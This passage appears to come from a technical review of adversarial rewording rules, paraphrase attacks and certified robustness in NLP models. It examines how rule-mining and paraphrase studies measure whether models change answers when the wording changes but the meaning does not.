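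"Where is the water bottles?" is a different sort of failure because it is ungrammatical but keeps its meaning. People who are learning English write such sentences, and a model that changes its answer from the table to the vending machine because of the error has a bug worth fixing. The subjects still had good reason to reject the rule, since VBP also matches "do", and the rule would change "What do the signs say?" to "What is the signs say?".

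Ribeiro and colleagues reply that such errors are why a person must approve each rule. In the slides for their talk, they put it more strongly: "Experts only accept good rules". The reply is fair for a rule like "VERB on → VERB", which most people would throw out after two examples. It is weaker for a rule with rare exceptions. Someone who approves "What NOUN → Which NOUN" also approves "Which time is it?", perhaps without having seen it, and can avoid this only by rejecting the whole rule. The subjects' acceptance is also the study's only measure of a good rule, and nobody counted how many of the sentences produced by the accepted rules were still sound.

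### An independent test on factual claims

Thorne and colleagues made such a count in 2019 on FEVER, a collection of claims that are each supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to settle from it. A system has to choose the right label and, for supported and refuted claims, also find the sentences that justify it. Thorne and colleagues tested the four best systems from a 2018 competition and two simpler ones.

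The researchers applied three sets of SEARs. They mined two against the winner of the competition, one using all 9,999 development claims and the other a sample of 1,000, and took the third from a film-review sentiment classifier. Each set produced between 3,668 and 7,386 new claims from the 9,999 test claims, while the researchers' 61 hand-written rules produced 21,348. They drew 1,000 claims from each source, balanced across the three labels, and gave them to the six systems.

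They then inspected about 100 claims from each source without knowing which one a claim came from. A claim was correct if it was grammatical and its label still followed from the original evidence, which amounts to equivalence for the task plus a condition on grammar. The share of correct claims is the correctness rate $c_a$ of an attack $a$, and it enters their main measure:

$$\mathrm{Potency}(a)=c_a\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\big(1-f(\hat Y_{s,a},Y_a)\big).$$

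Here $S$ is the set of systems, $\hat Y_{s,a}$ are the predictions of system $s$ on the altered claims, $Y_a$ are those claims' labels, and $f$ is a score between 0 and 1. The average is the raw potency, and multiplying it by $c_a$ gives less credit to an attack that produces faulty claims.

| Source of the claims | Raw potency (%) | Correctness rate (%) | Potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 hand-written rules | 63.16 | 89.5 | 56.53 |
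| Unmodified claims | 44.79 | 97.0 | 43.46 |
| SEARs, mined on all 9,999 claims | 57.84 | 62.5 | 36.15 |
| SEARs, mined on 1,000 claims | 53.90 | 55.0 | 29.65 |
| SEARs from the sentiment model | 47.36 | 50.0 | 23.68 |
| Synonyms plus round-trip translation | 65.64 | 34.0 | 22.32 |

All three sets of mined rules score lower than unaltered claims. They caused more wrong answers, but so many of the rewritten claims were faulty that correcting for them more than cancelled the gain. With about 100 claims per source, a rate near 60% is uncertain by roughly ten points either way. That is precise enough to establish the gap between the mined sets and the hand-written rules, but not the order of the three mined sets.

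Potency is a rough correction because it assumes that systems fail equally often on sound and faulty claims. If a rule reverses the truth of a claim but leaves the label unchanged, a system that judges the new claim correctly is marked wrong, so failures may well be more common among faulty claims. For the rules mined on all 9,999 claims, 37.5% of the claims were faulty and the systems failed on 57.84%. Depending on how much these two groups overlap, failures on sound claims made up between 20.3% and 57.8% of all claims. The same calculation gives 52.7% to 63.2% for the hand-written rules, so they probably exposed more real errors, but the ranges overlap.

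Most of the damage came from changes to very short words. All three rule sets often replaced "a" with "the", which made claims nonsensical or changed them enough to need a new label. This edit is especially harmful on FEVER because "is a" is the most common word pair in the training claims, appearing in about 13% of them by Thorne's count. "Frank Sinatra is a musician" is true, but "Frank Sinatra is the musician" is hardly a claim. The rules also changed other determiners and quantifiers and deleted words such as "only". Dropping "only" seldom affects the verdict of a film review, but dropping it from "The film won only one award" can make a false claim true. The rule "movie → film", however, worked well on FEVER too.

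For the attack in the bottom row of the table, Thorne and colleagues replaced nouns and adjectives with dictionary synonyms, sent the result through the 2018 translators, and ranked the outcomes by the same ratio of probabilities that Ribeiro and colleagues use. Sentences with low ratios had lost meaning, as expected. But some of those with the highest ratios were nonsense that repeated words many times, so Thorne and colleagues discarded the top quarter of the ranking as well as the bottom quarter. Because the semantic score is capped at 1, any of these nonsense sentences with a ratio above 1 would have received the maximum score.

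Mining on ten times as many claims raised correctness from 55.0% to 62.5% and raw potency by about four points, but it took more than two months instead of about a day.

These results would be more damaging to the 2018 method if people had first vetted the rules, and it seems that they had not. Thorne and colleagues quote the 2018 study's acceptance figures as 43.5% and 86.6%, but the procedure they describe includes no human review between the program's selection of rules and the rewriting of claims. It is less clear whether people had vetted the sentiment set, because Thorne and colleagues refer to the 2018 paper for it. The set can't have been just the five published sentiment rules, since none of those replaces "a" with "the". If it included approved rules, people had approved them for film reviews. The hand-written rules, by contrast, involved human judgement from the start. The test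 is best read as an evaluation of the automatic part of the method, whose filter is supposed to let through only rules that keep the meaning at least 90% of the time.

Thorne repeated the experiment for the 2022 thesis with new rule sets, again without mentioning any vetting. SEARs mined from the sentiment model were correct 66.9% of the time, and those mined against three fact-checking models only 27.5%, 19.6% and 18.3%. The hand-written rules, now 103 in three groups, ranged from 88.5% to 95.7%. Unmodified claims reached only 91.2% under the same inspection, so the hand-written rules added few faults or none. Thorne and others also used a version of the earlier hand-written rules as a baseline in a 2019 competition, where the organisers checked every submitted claim. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) gives this baseline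 a correctness rate of 82.33% and a potency of 49.68%. That correctness rate is the lowest for hand-written rules in any of these tests, but it is still well above the best rate for mined rules.

A likely reason for the very low rates is the way the program selects rules. It looks for rules that change many answers, and changing a question's meaning is a reliable way to change a reasonably good model's answer. Suppose 100 candidate rules pass the filter and 10 of them alter the meaning. If those 10 flip 60% of the answers they touch and the other 90 flip 2%, ranking by flips puts the 10 bad rules on top. The same effect would arise with any imperfect filter. It would also explain why the sentiment rules did best in 2022, since the program had not selected them for changing verdicts on facts, but not why they did worst in 2019. Ribeiro and colleagues weight each flip by its semantic score,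 which should partly offset the effect, but only to the extent that the score is accurate.

### Rule lists as specifications

Besides using a list of approved rules to describe bugs, a developer can use it to specify exactly what a model must do, which is to give the right answer to $x$ and the same answer to $r(x)$ for every rule $r$ on the list. Each SEAR replaces only the first match, and always in the same way, so 20 rules give at most 20 rewordings of any sentence, and a program can check them all.

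Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, give the measure for such a check. Let $R(x)$ be the set of all permitted versions of $x$, including $x$ itself. The exhaustive accuracy on $n$ labelled examples is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\,f(z)=y_i\ \text{ for every } z\in R(x_i)\,\big].$$

Exhaustive accuracy counts an example as correct only if the model is right about every version of it. If each rule applies once and on its own, exhaustive accuracy equals ordinary accuracy times (1 − the flip rate of the whole list). The photograph model was 55.6% accurate, and the mined rules that subjects accepted flipped an average of 14.2% of its right answers, so its exhaustive accuracy was about 47.7%.

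The weak point is again whether the rules keep the meaning. The 90% filter checks only how often a rule does so, but a specification must hold for every input. A rule that just passes may require the wrong answer on one sentence in ten. If four such rules match the same sentence, and their failures are independent, the chance that all four rewordings are sound is $0.9^4$, or about 66%. A model that met the specification perfectly would give the wrong answer wherever the rules required it. For example, deleting "only" can change whether a claim is true, so a fact-checker proven to ignore that deletion would have the defect that Jia and Liang described as overstability.

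Users also combine rewordings. If $k$ rules match separate parts of a sentence, there are $2^k$ versions of it, which is over a million for twenty rules. Zhang and colleagues designed a language for writing specifications that covers these combinations. Each transformation has a pattern, a set of replacements for what it matches, and a limit on how often it may apply. A SEAR is nearly a special case with one replacement and a limit of one, but its pattern needs part-of-speech tags, and a SEAR always applies to the first match.

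Two transformations cannot both apply to overlapping text. In "What color is the jet?", the rules "What NOUN → Which NOUN" and "color → colour" both match "color", so the specification would include "Which color" and "What colour" but not "Which colour". A developer who wanted that version would have to add a rule for it.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models to satisfy their specifications. Ideally, training would use the worst version of every sentence, but there may be too many versions to try. Searching for a bad version gives a lower bound on the worst error, because the search may miss a worse one. The alternative is to calculate an upper bound. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so it is possible to draw a box around the numbers for a word and all its permitted replacements, then work out the range of outputs the whole box can produce. If every output in that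 range is right, the model is right on every version inside the box. But the bound can be far too pessimistic, because the box also contains many points that correspond to no word. Their method, A3T, uses boxes for replacements that keep the text the same length and uses search for the rest. It could handle "movie → film" with a box, but would need search for "DET NOUN is → It is" because that rule shortens the text.

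One test used sentences from film reviews and allowed up to two deletions of minor words such as "the", two duplicated words and two synonyms:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under a search for failures (%) | Exhaustive accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.4 | 54.8 | 42.4 |
| With random altered copies | 81.0 | 56.1 | 46.2 |
| With copies found by HotFlip | 81.2 | 69.0 | 51.0 |
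| A3T, with full search | 77.7 | 69.8 | 59.8 |

For the normally trained model, the HotFlip search missed failures on 12.4% of the sentences, so a search that finds no failures is weak evidence that none exist. Combinations of changes also matter, since the same model's exhaustive accuracy was 64.4% without the duplicated words and 42.4% with them. A3T raised exhaustive accuracy with duplicated words by 17.4 points but lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.7 points, and the model still got at least one version wrong for two sentences in five.

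The results in the last column are proven only for the test sentences, because Zhang and colleagues obtained them by trying every permitted version of each one. This exhaustive check is feasible only for modest specifications. A 56-word sentence with up to four deletions and two synonyms has at most 68,002 versions, but a 300-character text with up to four deleted characters and one typing slip has about 20 billion.

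None of this tests whether the transformations keep the meaning. Zhang and colleagues' examples include "They are school" as a version of "They are at school", and "a dreaming casting of solid female talent" for "a dream cast of solid female talent". The second changed a model's prediction from positive to negative. The phrase is still favourable, so the change counts as an error on the task, but few people would write that phrase. A list of approved SEARs would be a narrower and more realistic specification, and the method for checking it already exists.

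A3T could not handle recurrent networks, which read a text word by word as the photograph model does. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes a later method, ARC, that gives guarantees for such networks over the same kind of programmable transformations. Other work drops the rules and limits the number of character edits, as in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025). Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. It is easy to compute but is a poor measure of meaning. The subjects rejected "on → in", which has a distance of 1, and accepted "movie → film", which has a distance of 5.

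Verification researchers call a closely related problem the "embedding gap", the mismatch between the region of numbers that a proof covers and the meaning of the sentences that the region is supposed to represent. *NLP verification towards a general methodology for certifying robustness* (2025) tries to reduce this gap by shaping the regions with a more precise geometric estimate of how similar sentences are in meaning. The estimate serves the same purpose as the semantic score did in 2018, and the less accurate it is, the less relevant a proof about the region becomes.

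## What a flipped answer is evidence of

If a rewording keeps the meaning, a flipped answer shows that the model's output depends on the wording, but not why. The training data may have lacked the new wording. The model may have learned an accidental link between a word and a label, so that replacing the word with a synonym changes the prediction. Or the model may have given a correct answer in a form that the scoring program didn't expect and marked wrong. A developer can address the first by adding the missing wordings to the training data, the second by balancing the data, and the third by fixing the scoring program, which doesn't require changing the model.

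### Wordings missing from the training data

Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the success of two rules that fooled the model that answers questions about photographs to gaps in its training data. The data contained no questions beginning with "Which". They say the rule "color → colour" probably works because the data were collected with an American bias.

The mechanism is plausible because training adjusts a network's representation of a word only on examples that contain the word, so a new word has a representation that is arbitrary or shared with every other unknown word. The rest of the question still helps. In both published failures on "colour", the wrong answer is still a colour (green instead of pink, blue instead of gray), perhaps because the four options revealed the type of answer.

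Missing words are a poor explanation for the sentiment rules. "Movie" and "film" must be among the most common words in any collection of film reviews, yet swapping them caused errors in both directions. Missing word pairs could still be the cause, since fastText also uses pairs of neighbouring words, and a pair such as "excellent movie" may be missing from the training data even if both words are common. But nearly every sentence contains some combination of words that the training data lack, so this explanation is very hard to refute without counting how often each wording appears. If flips cluster on rare wordings, a gap in the data is the likely cause, but if they persist where both versions are common, the cause is something else. Retraining with the missing wordings is a further test, which Ribeiro and colleagues also tried.

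### Accidental links between words and labels

The arithmetic of fastText makes it easy to see how a link between a word and a label could cause a flip. The model averages over the $n$ words and word pairs in a sentence. If $s(u)$ is the amount by which item $u$ favours "positive" over "negative", then, apart from a constant, the sentence scores

$$\mathrm{score}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(u_i),$$

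and the model predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. Replacing "movie" with "film" shifts the score by $(s(\text{film})-s(\text{movie}))/n$, plus a correction for the word pairs. The prediction flips only if the score was already closer to zero than the size of this shift. Short sentences such as "Excellent film" are more exposed because $n$ is small.

If we ignore the pairs, the shift has the same direction in every sentence. The published examples mostly fit this. Both examples of "movie → film" go from negative to positive, and both of "film → movie" go from positive to negative, as they would if "film" were more common in favourable reviews. The rule "this → that" has one example in each direction, which a link to a single word can't explain. Two examples per rule are weak evidence, but it would be easy to count the directions of all the flips.

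Yuan and colleagues looked for such links on a larger scale. They trained 63 text classifiers of different designs on two tasks: labelling film-review snippets as positive or negative, and sorting news items from the AG News collection by topic. They wanted replacement rules that would fool nearly all of these models without being fitted to each one.

Yuan and colleagues first measured how often a text altered to fool one model also fooled another. Texts that fooled one LSTM, a network that processes text word by word, fooled other LSTMs 44.8% of the time, but fooled models of the BERT family, which are trained on large amounts of general text before being trained on the task, only 19.0% of the time. Whether a model divides text into words, parts of words or characters affected these rates even more than its architecture did. They then used a genetic algorithm to search for a small group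 of models whose weaknesses were shared by as many of the others as possible, and mined rules with a group of six.

Their mining procedure goes through the training texts and tries every permitted replacement for every word. The replacements are synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, with the same part of speech. For each replacement $w\to\hat w$ in a text $x$ with correct label $z$, giving the altered text $\hat x$, it adds up how far the group's score for the right label falls and how far the scores for the wrong labels rise:

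$$\big[g_z(x)-g_z(\hat x)\big]+\sum_{z'\neq z}\big[g_{z'}(\hat x)-g_{z'}(x)\big].$$

Here $g_z$ is the average score that the six models give to label $z$. A rule's priority is the average of this quantity over all training texts with label $z$ that contain $w$. To attack a new text, the program applies the matching rules in order of priority, changing at most 30% of the words. It doesn't query the model under attack, but it uses the text's correct label to choose the rules.

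To find out whether the rules reflect the data, Yuan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI). In its usual form, the PMI of a word $w$ and a label $z$ is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,z)=\log_2\frac{p(w,z)}{p(w)\,p(z)},$$

where $p(w,z)$ is the probability that the word and the label occur together. It is 0 if the word is equally common under every label, positive if the word favours $z$, and negative if it avoids $z$. With two equally common labels, a word with 80% of its uses in positive reviews has a PMI of $\log_2(0.8/0.5)$, or about 0.68, with "positive".

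The published values reach 6.478, more than this formula allows for two equal classes, so they must include some scaling. They can still be converted back into shares, because raising 2 to each of a word's two values gives numbers that add up to about 89 for nearly every word listed. On that reading, about 60% of the uses of "average" were in positive snippets, compared with only 5% for "mediocre". "Brilliant" was 81% positive, while its supposed synonym "brainy" occurred only in negative snippets. "Toilet" occurred only in negative snippets and "bathroom" only in positive ones.

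The last pair is the clearest accident, since neither word has anything to do with the quality of a film. It also suggests that accidental links and missing data overlap more than they seem to. A word that occurs once in the training data appears under only one label, so the most extreme links will often involve rare words, and more data would weaken them.

For comparison, Yuan and colleagues built a second set of rules from PMI alone, using word counts and no model. They also ran two search methods, PWWS and a genetic attack, which query the target model during the search. The table gives the percentage of texts on which each method succeeded.

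| Method | Queries per text (news / reviews) | News, all 63 models | News, BERT | Reviews, all 63 models | Reviews, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined rules | 0 / 0 | 69.0 | 33.0 | 87.7 | 58.3 |
| Rules from PMI alone | 0 / 0 | 39.6 | 19.7 | 79.0 | 45.1 |
| PWWS | 176 / 98 | 69.1 | 33.2 | 92.0 | 78.5 |
| Genetic attack | 381 / 131 | 82.4 | 65.5 | 95.8 | 92.8 |

The second row is the best evidence for accidental links. Counting words in the training data was enough to fool the models on 79.0% of the reviews, nine-tenths of the rate the mined rules achieved, and on a little over half of the news items. On a third task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the mined rules fooled three models on 68% to 74% of the examples, though none of these models had been used in the mining.

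But the table has no row for random synonyms. Changing up to six words in a twenty-word snippet would do some damage regardless of how the words are linked to the labels, and without that baseline it isn't clear how much of the 79.0% is due to PMI.

The substitutions were also chosen much less carefully than the 2018 rules. "Average → mediocre" makes a review harsher, so a model that then rates it lower may be correct. "Brilliant → brainy" changes the meaning of praise for a film. One of the news items that fooled all 63 models had "President Bush" changed to "Chairman Bush", and another had "Nortel Networks" changed to "Nortel Web". Some of these attacks succeeded because the dictionary supplied a poor synonym, so the success rates are best read as upper limits on oversensitivity.

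BERT's lower flip rates are consistent with both explanations, because pretraining on general text exposes the model to wordings missing from the task data and also weakens the chance correlations between words and labels in a small dataset. Telling the explanations apart would require comparing replacements that are equally common in training but differ in how strongly they favour a label.

### Right answers that the scoring marks wrong

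Scoring can't explain many of the flips in the 2018 results, because two of the three models picked from a fixed set of answers. The third, BiDAF, did not, and some of its flips may be answers that were just too short or too long. In the opening example, "teacher misconduct" counted as a flip although it overlaps with the correct answer.

The problem is much bigger with language models that write freely. A common shortcut for multiple-choice tests is log-likelihood scoring, which takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. If the instructions lead the model to reply in a different format, the probabilities may reflect the format more than the content. Rigid matching of written answers has a similar flaw. One standard measure gives "Fifty years" half marks when the reference answer is "50 years".

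Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such scoring produces much of the reported sensitivity to wording. They tested seven language models on six benchmarks, each with twelve versions of the surrounding instructions, and compared the usual scoring with grading by another language model that was given the reference answer. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The paper gives the range under the judge as 0.17, which must be an error, since twelve values with that standard deviation can't span more than about 0.025. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable with the judge, as the average correlation between instruction versions rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

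In mathematics, the conventional scorer already simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent ones, and Hua and colleagues found it about as stable as the judge. So the improvement depends on recognising a right answer in any form, not on using a language model.

Hua and colleagues take their human check as a sign that the instructions have minimal effect, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve versions of the instructions. The verdict was the same every time on 73% of the questions. On the other 27%, at least one version changed a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, even with people marking. For GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, that share was 48%. A verdict can also stay the same because the answer is wrong every time. SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, had the highest agreement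 at 88%, but GPT-4.1-mini, which supplied those answers, gets only about one in six SimpleQA questions right. Since only the instructions varied, the experiment doesn't directly address the rewording of questions.

*JudgeSense* (2026) adds another objection, which is that even if using a judge reduces a benchmark's sensitivity, the judge's own sensitivity still has to be measured. It provides a benchmark for doing so. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent sets of instructions led GPT-4o-mini to prefer the same response on eight questions out of ten, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. Ten questions are very few, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than comparing an answer with a reference. When the task was comparison with a reference, Hua and colleagues found that their judge agreed closely with people on every benchmark except one about stories, where the people also agreed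 less with each other.

### From mined rules to invariance tests

Two years after publishing the rules, Ribeiro and colleagues generalised the idea in CheckList as the invariance test. The tester makes an edit that shouldn't affect the answer and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The edit can come from a mined rule, or the tester can think of it without any search. The test needs no labels because it compares two predictions with each other instead of with the truth. Its failure rate therefore includes inputs that the model got wrong before the edit, which a flip rate excludes.

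"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" tested commercial sentiment models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, as well as BERT and RoBERTa, on tweets about airlines. Replacing neutral words, such as "the" with "our" in a complaint about a continuing nightmare, changed between 9.4% and 16.2% of the predictions, depending on the model. Adding random web addresses and user names changed 7.4% to 24.8%, and swapping two neighbouring letters changed 3.8% to 10.4%. Some of these changes may reflect only a small shift in probability. For BERT and RoBERTa, a probability of "positive" between one third and two thirds counted as neutral, so an edit that lowered it from 0.67 to 0.66 would change the label from positive to neutral.

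BERT and RoBERTa had to decide whether two questions from Quora ask the same thing. Replacing words with synonyms changed each model's answer on about 13% of pairs. One of the failures came from changing "organized" to "organised", much like "color → colour". When one question was a rewording of the other, as with "Can I gain weight from not eating enough?" and "Do you think I can gain weight from not eating enough?", BERT missed the match in 69.0% of cases and RoBERTa in 25.0%. Both models were about 91% accurate on the ordinary test and had been trained on far more English than the systems of 2018, so a lack of general vocabulary can't have been the main cause of these failures.

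### Averages and individual answers in language models

These figures are old, but much larger models fail in the same way. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases written by GPT-4o mini. It kept the options in the same order and always took the most probable answer, so that chance played no part. On average, a model gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original wording. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

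The average probably understates how often working models change their answers. Six of the 34 models scored about 24% on everything, with nearly identical results, as they would if they always chose the same option. A model that does this never changes its answer. If that was true of all six, the average for the other 28 was about 18% to 36%.

The evidence that the paraphrases kept the meaning is weak. The number of distinct answers can't fall as paraphrases are added, so the steady rise that Lunardi and colleagues treat as a sign of quality would have passed as one with any paraphrases. A better sign is that the first and fifth paraphrases gave the same average accuracy. But the instructions to GPT-4o mini asked it to complete sentence fragments naturally, which is risky for HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the right ending for an unfinished passage.

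Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked their paraphrases more carefully in *Same Question, Different Answers*. A language model and a separate program for detecting logical consequence both had to accept each paraphrase, and people who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed with the result 92% to 98% of the time. The 13 models gave free-form answers, again without random sampling. For factual questions, four judge models marked the answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

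Their results depend greatly on whether one looks at averages or at single answers. Let $a$ be the share of questions that go from right to wrong under rewording, and $b$ the share that go from wrong to right. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy}=b-a,\qquad \text{share of changed verdicts}=a+b.$$

A model can lose many correct answers and gain as many others, leaving its accuracy unchanged. The 2018 search could reveal only $a$. In the table, the first two columns of figures compare the original wording with the majority verdict over all wordings. The last column gives the share of questions with more than one verdict.

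| Model | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Changed verdicts (%) | More than one verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA (facts) | +0.1 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | GSM8K (arithmetic) | −0.4 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | TruthfulQA (facts) | 0.0 | 23.1 | 39.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | TruthfulQA (facts) | −2.8 | 13.7 | 25.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | MATH-500 (mathematics) | +3.8 | 22.0 | 31.8 |

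For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the two equations give $a\approx1.8\%$ and $b\approx1.3\%$. On the factual benchmarks, some verdicts change between a wrong answer and a refusal, so they can't be split this way.

A stricter check on meaning makes the best models look more stable. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve every paraphrase, the share of GSM8K verdicts that changed fell from 3.09% to 1.98% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.66% to 1.35% for GPT-4.1-mini. For LLaMA-3 8B it hardly moved, from 13.68% to 13.10%. Faghih and colleagues correctly conclude that the pattern survives, but a third to a half of the two GPT-4.1 models' apparent failures seem to have come from faulty paraphrases, whereas the weaker model's failures were mostly its own. When a model seldom errs, questions whose meaning changed cause a larger share of its flips.

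The same flaw may explain why every model's average accuracy across all wordings of the GSM8K questions was 3 to 6 points lower than on the originals. People disagreed with the automatic check on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs, which is enough to account for the drop. Accuracy by majority verdict, which a single bad paraphrase seldom changes, fell by at most 3.3 points, and by only 0.4 for GPT-4.1.

Gaps in vocabulary are unlikely to cause these flips, since the models have read enormous amounts of text. But unfamiliar wording may still matter if a benchmark was part of a model's training data, because the model has seen the original questions and not the paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues found that the original wording tended to have a larger advantage on older benchmarks, but with only six benchmarks the correlation was not significant. Faghih and colleagues object that memory can't fully explain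 the flips, because many answers went from wrong to right. For some models, rewording produced correct answers to as many as 30% more of the questions, so the models evidently had knowledge that the original wording didn't elicit.

The drop in accuracy also depends on the kind of rewording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading models of 2025 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The worst of three kinds of paraphrase lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by an average of 0.38 points and that of GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, by 5.66. The worst typing and spacing errors lowered it by 6.49 and 9.32 points, respectively. Romanou and colleagues note that a paraphrase by GPT-4o may even make a question easier by putting it into standard English. Models may therefore do worse with rewordings that people write.

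Round-trip translation is still used for such tests. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes a service that applies any of 68 edits to a text, including translation through a chosen pivot language, contractions, and changing "color" to "colour". Users have to test models themselves, but Tran reports preview results for four of the simpler edits on 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions, with the options and the correct answer held fixed. Realistic typing errors lowered accuracy by 2.30 points on average and doubled spaces by 0.34. Confusing similar words, as in "Which off the following", lowered it by 0.85 points, a net loss of about ten correct answers, but around fifty answers changed in each model. If all fifty changed between right and wrong, roughly thirty became wrong and twenty became right.

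A separate language model judged that the published examples had kept their meaning. In one of them, a doubled space changed the answer to "Which of these objects is opaque?" from a brick wall to stained glass windows. Elsewhere, however, the same model wrongly accepted a question beginning "Why did the capital of France" as equivalent to "What is the capital of France". Tran also used log-likelihood scoring, which Hua and colleagues criticise, so some of the fifty changes may be artefacts of that method.

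Some models barely react to rewording on average. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models choose between helping a person or animal at little risk and saving an object about to be damaged. In one experiment, the conversation included the model's own earlier statements about the risks, which the researchers paraphrased as a control. Qwen3.5-27B chose the side facing the greater damage 39.84% of the time before the paraphrase and 38.80% after it. The other model, dots3-note-prev, went from 97.14% to 91.41%. Removing the risk information altogether lowered its rate to 81.51%, so rewording alone had more than a third of the effect of removal. The null result for Qwen is an average over 96 conversations with four responses each, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

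### Randomness from run to run

The models of 2018 always gave the same output for the same input, so only the edit could have changed the answer. Language models usually pick their words partly at random. If a model gets a question right with probability $p$ on each attempt, two attempts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. At $p=0.9$ that is 18%, even with no rewording. An experimenter who asks each version once would count these disagreements as flips.

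Lunardi, Hua and Faghih and their colleagues avoided this by always taking the model's most probable output. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, and they describe their estimate of sensitivity as an upper bound for that reason. They split the variance of right and wrong answers into a part due to the difficulty of the questions and a part due to wording. If $p_i$ is now the share of versions of question $i$ that the model gets right, the split is

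$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_i(p_i)+\mathbb{E}_i\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big],$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For some models the second term is up to half of the total. That sounds alarming, but a model that is right 90% of the time has a total variance of only 0.09. Half of it is 0.045, which means that two randomly chosen versions of a question would get different verdicts 9% of the time. The versions include typing errors and stray symbols as well as paraphrases.

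How much of this is chance depends on the task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), repeating the same prompt with the same model accounted for 10% to 34% of the variance in creative writing tasks. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), repeating a run accounted for only 0.6% to 1.2% of the variance on reasoning benchmarks, but that figure covers shifts that affect a whole run. A single answer that changes between runs would be counted in the residual, which was about a quarter of the variance, so individual answers can be unstable even when the average is stable.

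We seem to need less allowance for chance when a stronger model flips its answer. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), models such as Gemini-2.5-pro and o4-mini answered rephrased yes-or-no questions almost entirely one way, while Llama-3.1's answers were closer to an even split.

Training also involves chance, and always choosing the most probable output doesn't remove it. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) compared eight copies of a small language model that differed only in the random seed used in training. On HellaSwag and similar benchmarks, where the wrong options are nearly as probable as the right one, changing the seed alone could change which option the model ranked first. An answer that close to a tie will flip under almost any edit, so the particular edit explains very little. A developer could check for this by training several copies of a model and applying the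 same rule to each. If "What NOUN → Which NOUN" flips the answers to the same questions in every copy, the cause lies in the data or the design. If it flips different answers in each copy, they are mostly near-ties.

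## Whether retraining on rule-rewritten data fixed the failures

If a model fails because its training data lacked a wording, or linked a word to a label by accident, the right additional data should repair it. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on two of their three systems, the photograph model and the sentiment model. Using the rules that at least 20 of the 26 trained subjects had accepted (four for photographs and 16 for reviews), they retrained each model on the original training examples and the rewritten copies together. If $D$ is the training set, $R$ the accepted rules and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong prediction, and if each rule makes its own copy, this rule augmentation looks for the model $f$ that minimises

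$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\sum_{r\in R,\;r(x)\neq x}\ell\big(f(r(x)),y\big)\Big].$$

The first term is ordinary training, and the inner sum asks for the same label $y$ on every rewritten copy of $x$.

To check whether retraining fixed the bugs, the researchers built a sensitivity set by applying the same rules to validation inputs that the model had predicted correctly. A model free of these bugs would make no errors on this set.

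| Model | Errors on ordinary validation data | Errors on the sensitivity set |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, original | 44.4% | 12.6% |
| Photographs, retrained | 45.7% | 1.4% |
| Reviews, original | 22.1% | 12.6% |
| Reviews, retrained | 21.3% | 3.4% |

The error rate on the sensitivity set fell by 89% for photographs and by 73% for reviews.

The two models probably improved for different reasons. The photograph model's original training data had no questions that began with "Which", and the rewritten copies added thousands. In the reviews, the copies could cancel accidental links between words and labels. In an invented example, "film" occurs in 300 favourable and 200 unfavourable snippets, and "movie" in 200 favourable and 300 unfavourable ones. Applying both "movie → film" and "film → movie" gives every snippet that contains one word a copy with the other word and the same label. Each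 word then occurs in 500 favourable and 500 unfavourable snippets, which removes the difference that fastText could have learned. These copies would not remove an accidental link between "picture" and a label.

Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the changes in ordinary accuracy to chance, saying that retraining with a different random seed would have similar effects. This is plausible for the reviews, where 0.8 points is at most eight of Kotzias's 1,000 sentences. For the photographs, 1.3 points on about 28,000 questions is a net loss of about 360 right answers, too many to explain by which questions happened to be in the validation set. A different seed could still explain the loss, but the 2018 paper gives no figure for how much accuracy varies between seeds.

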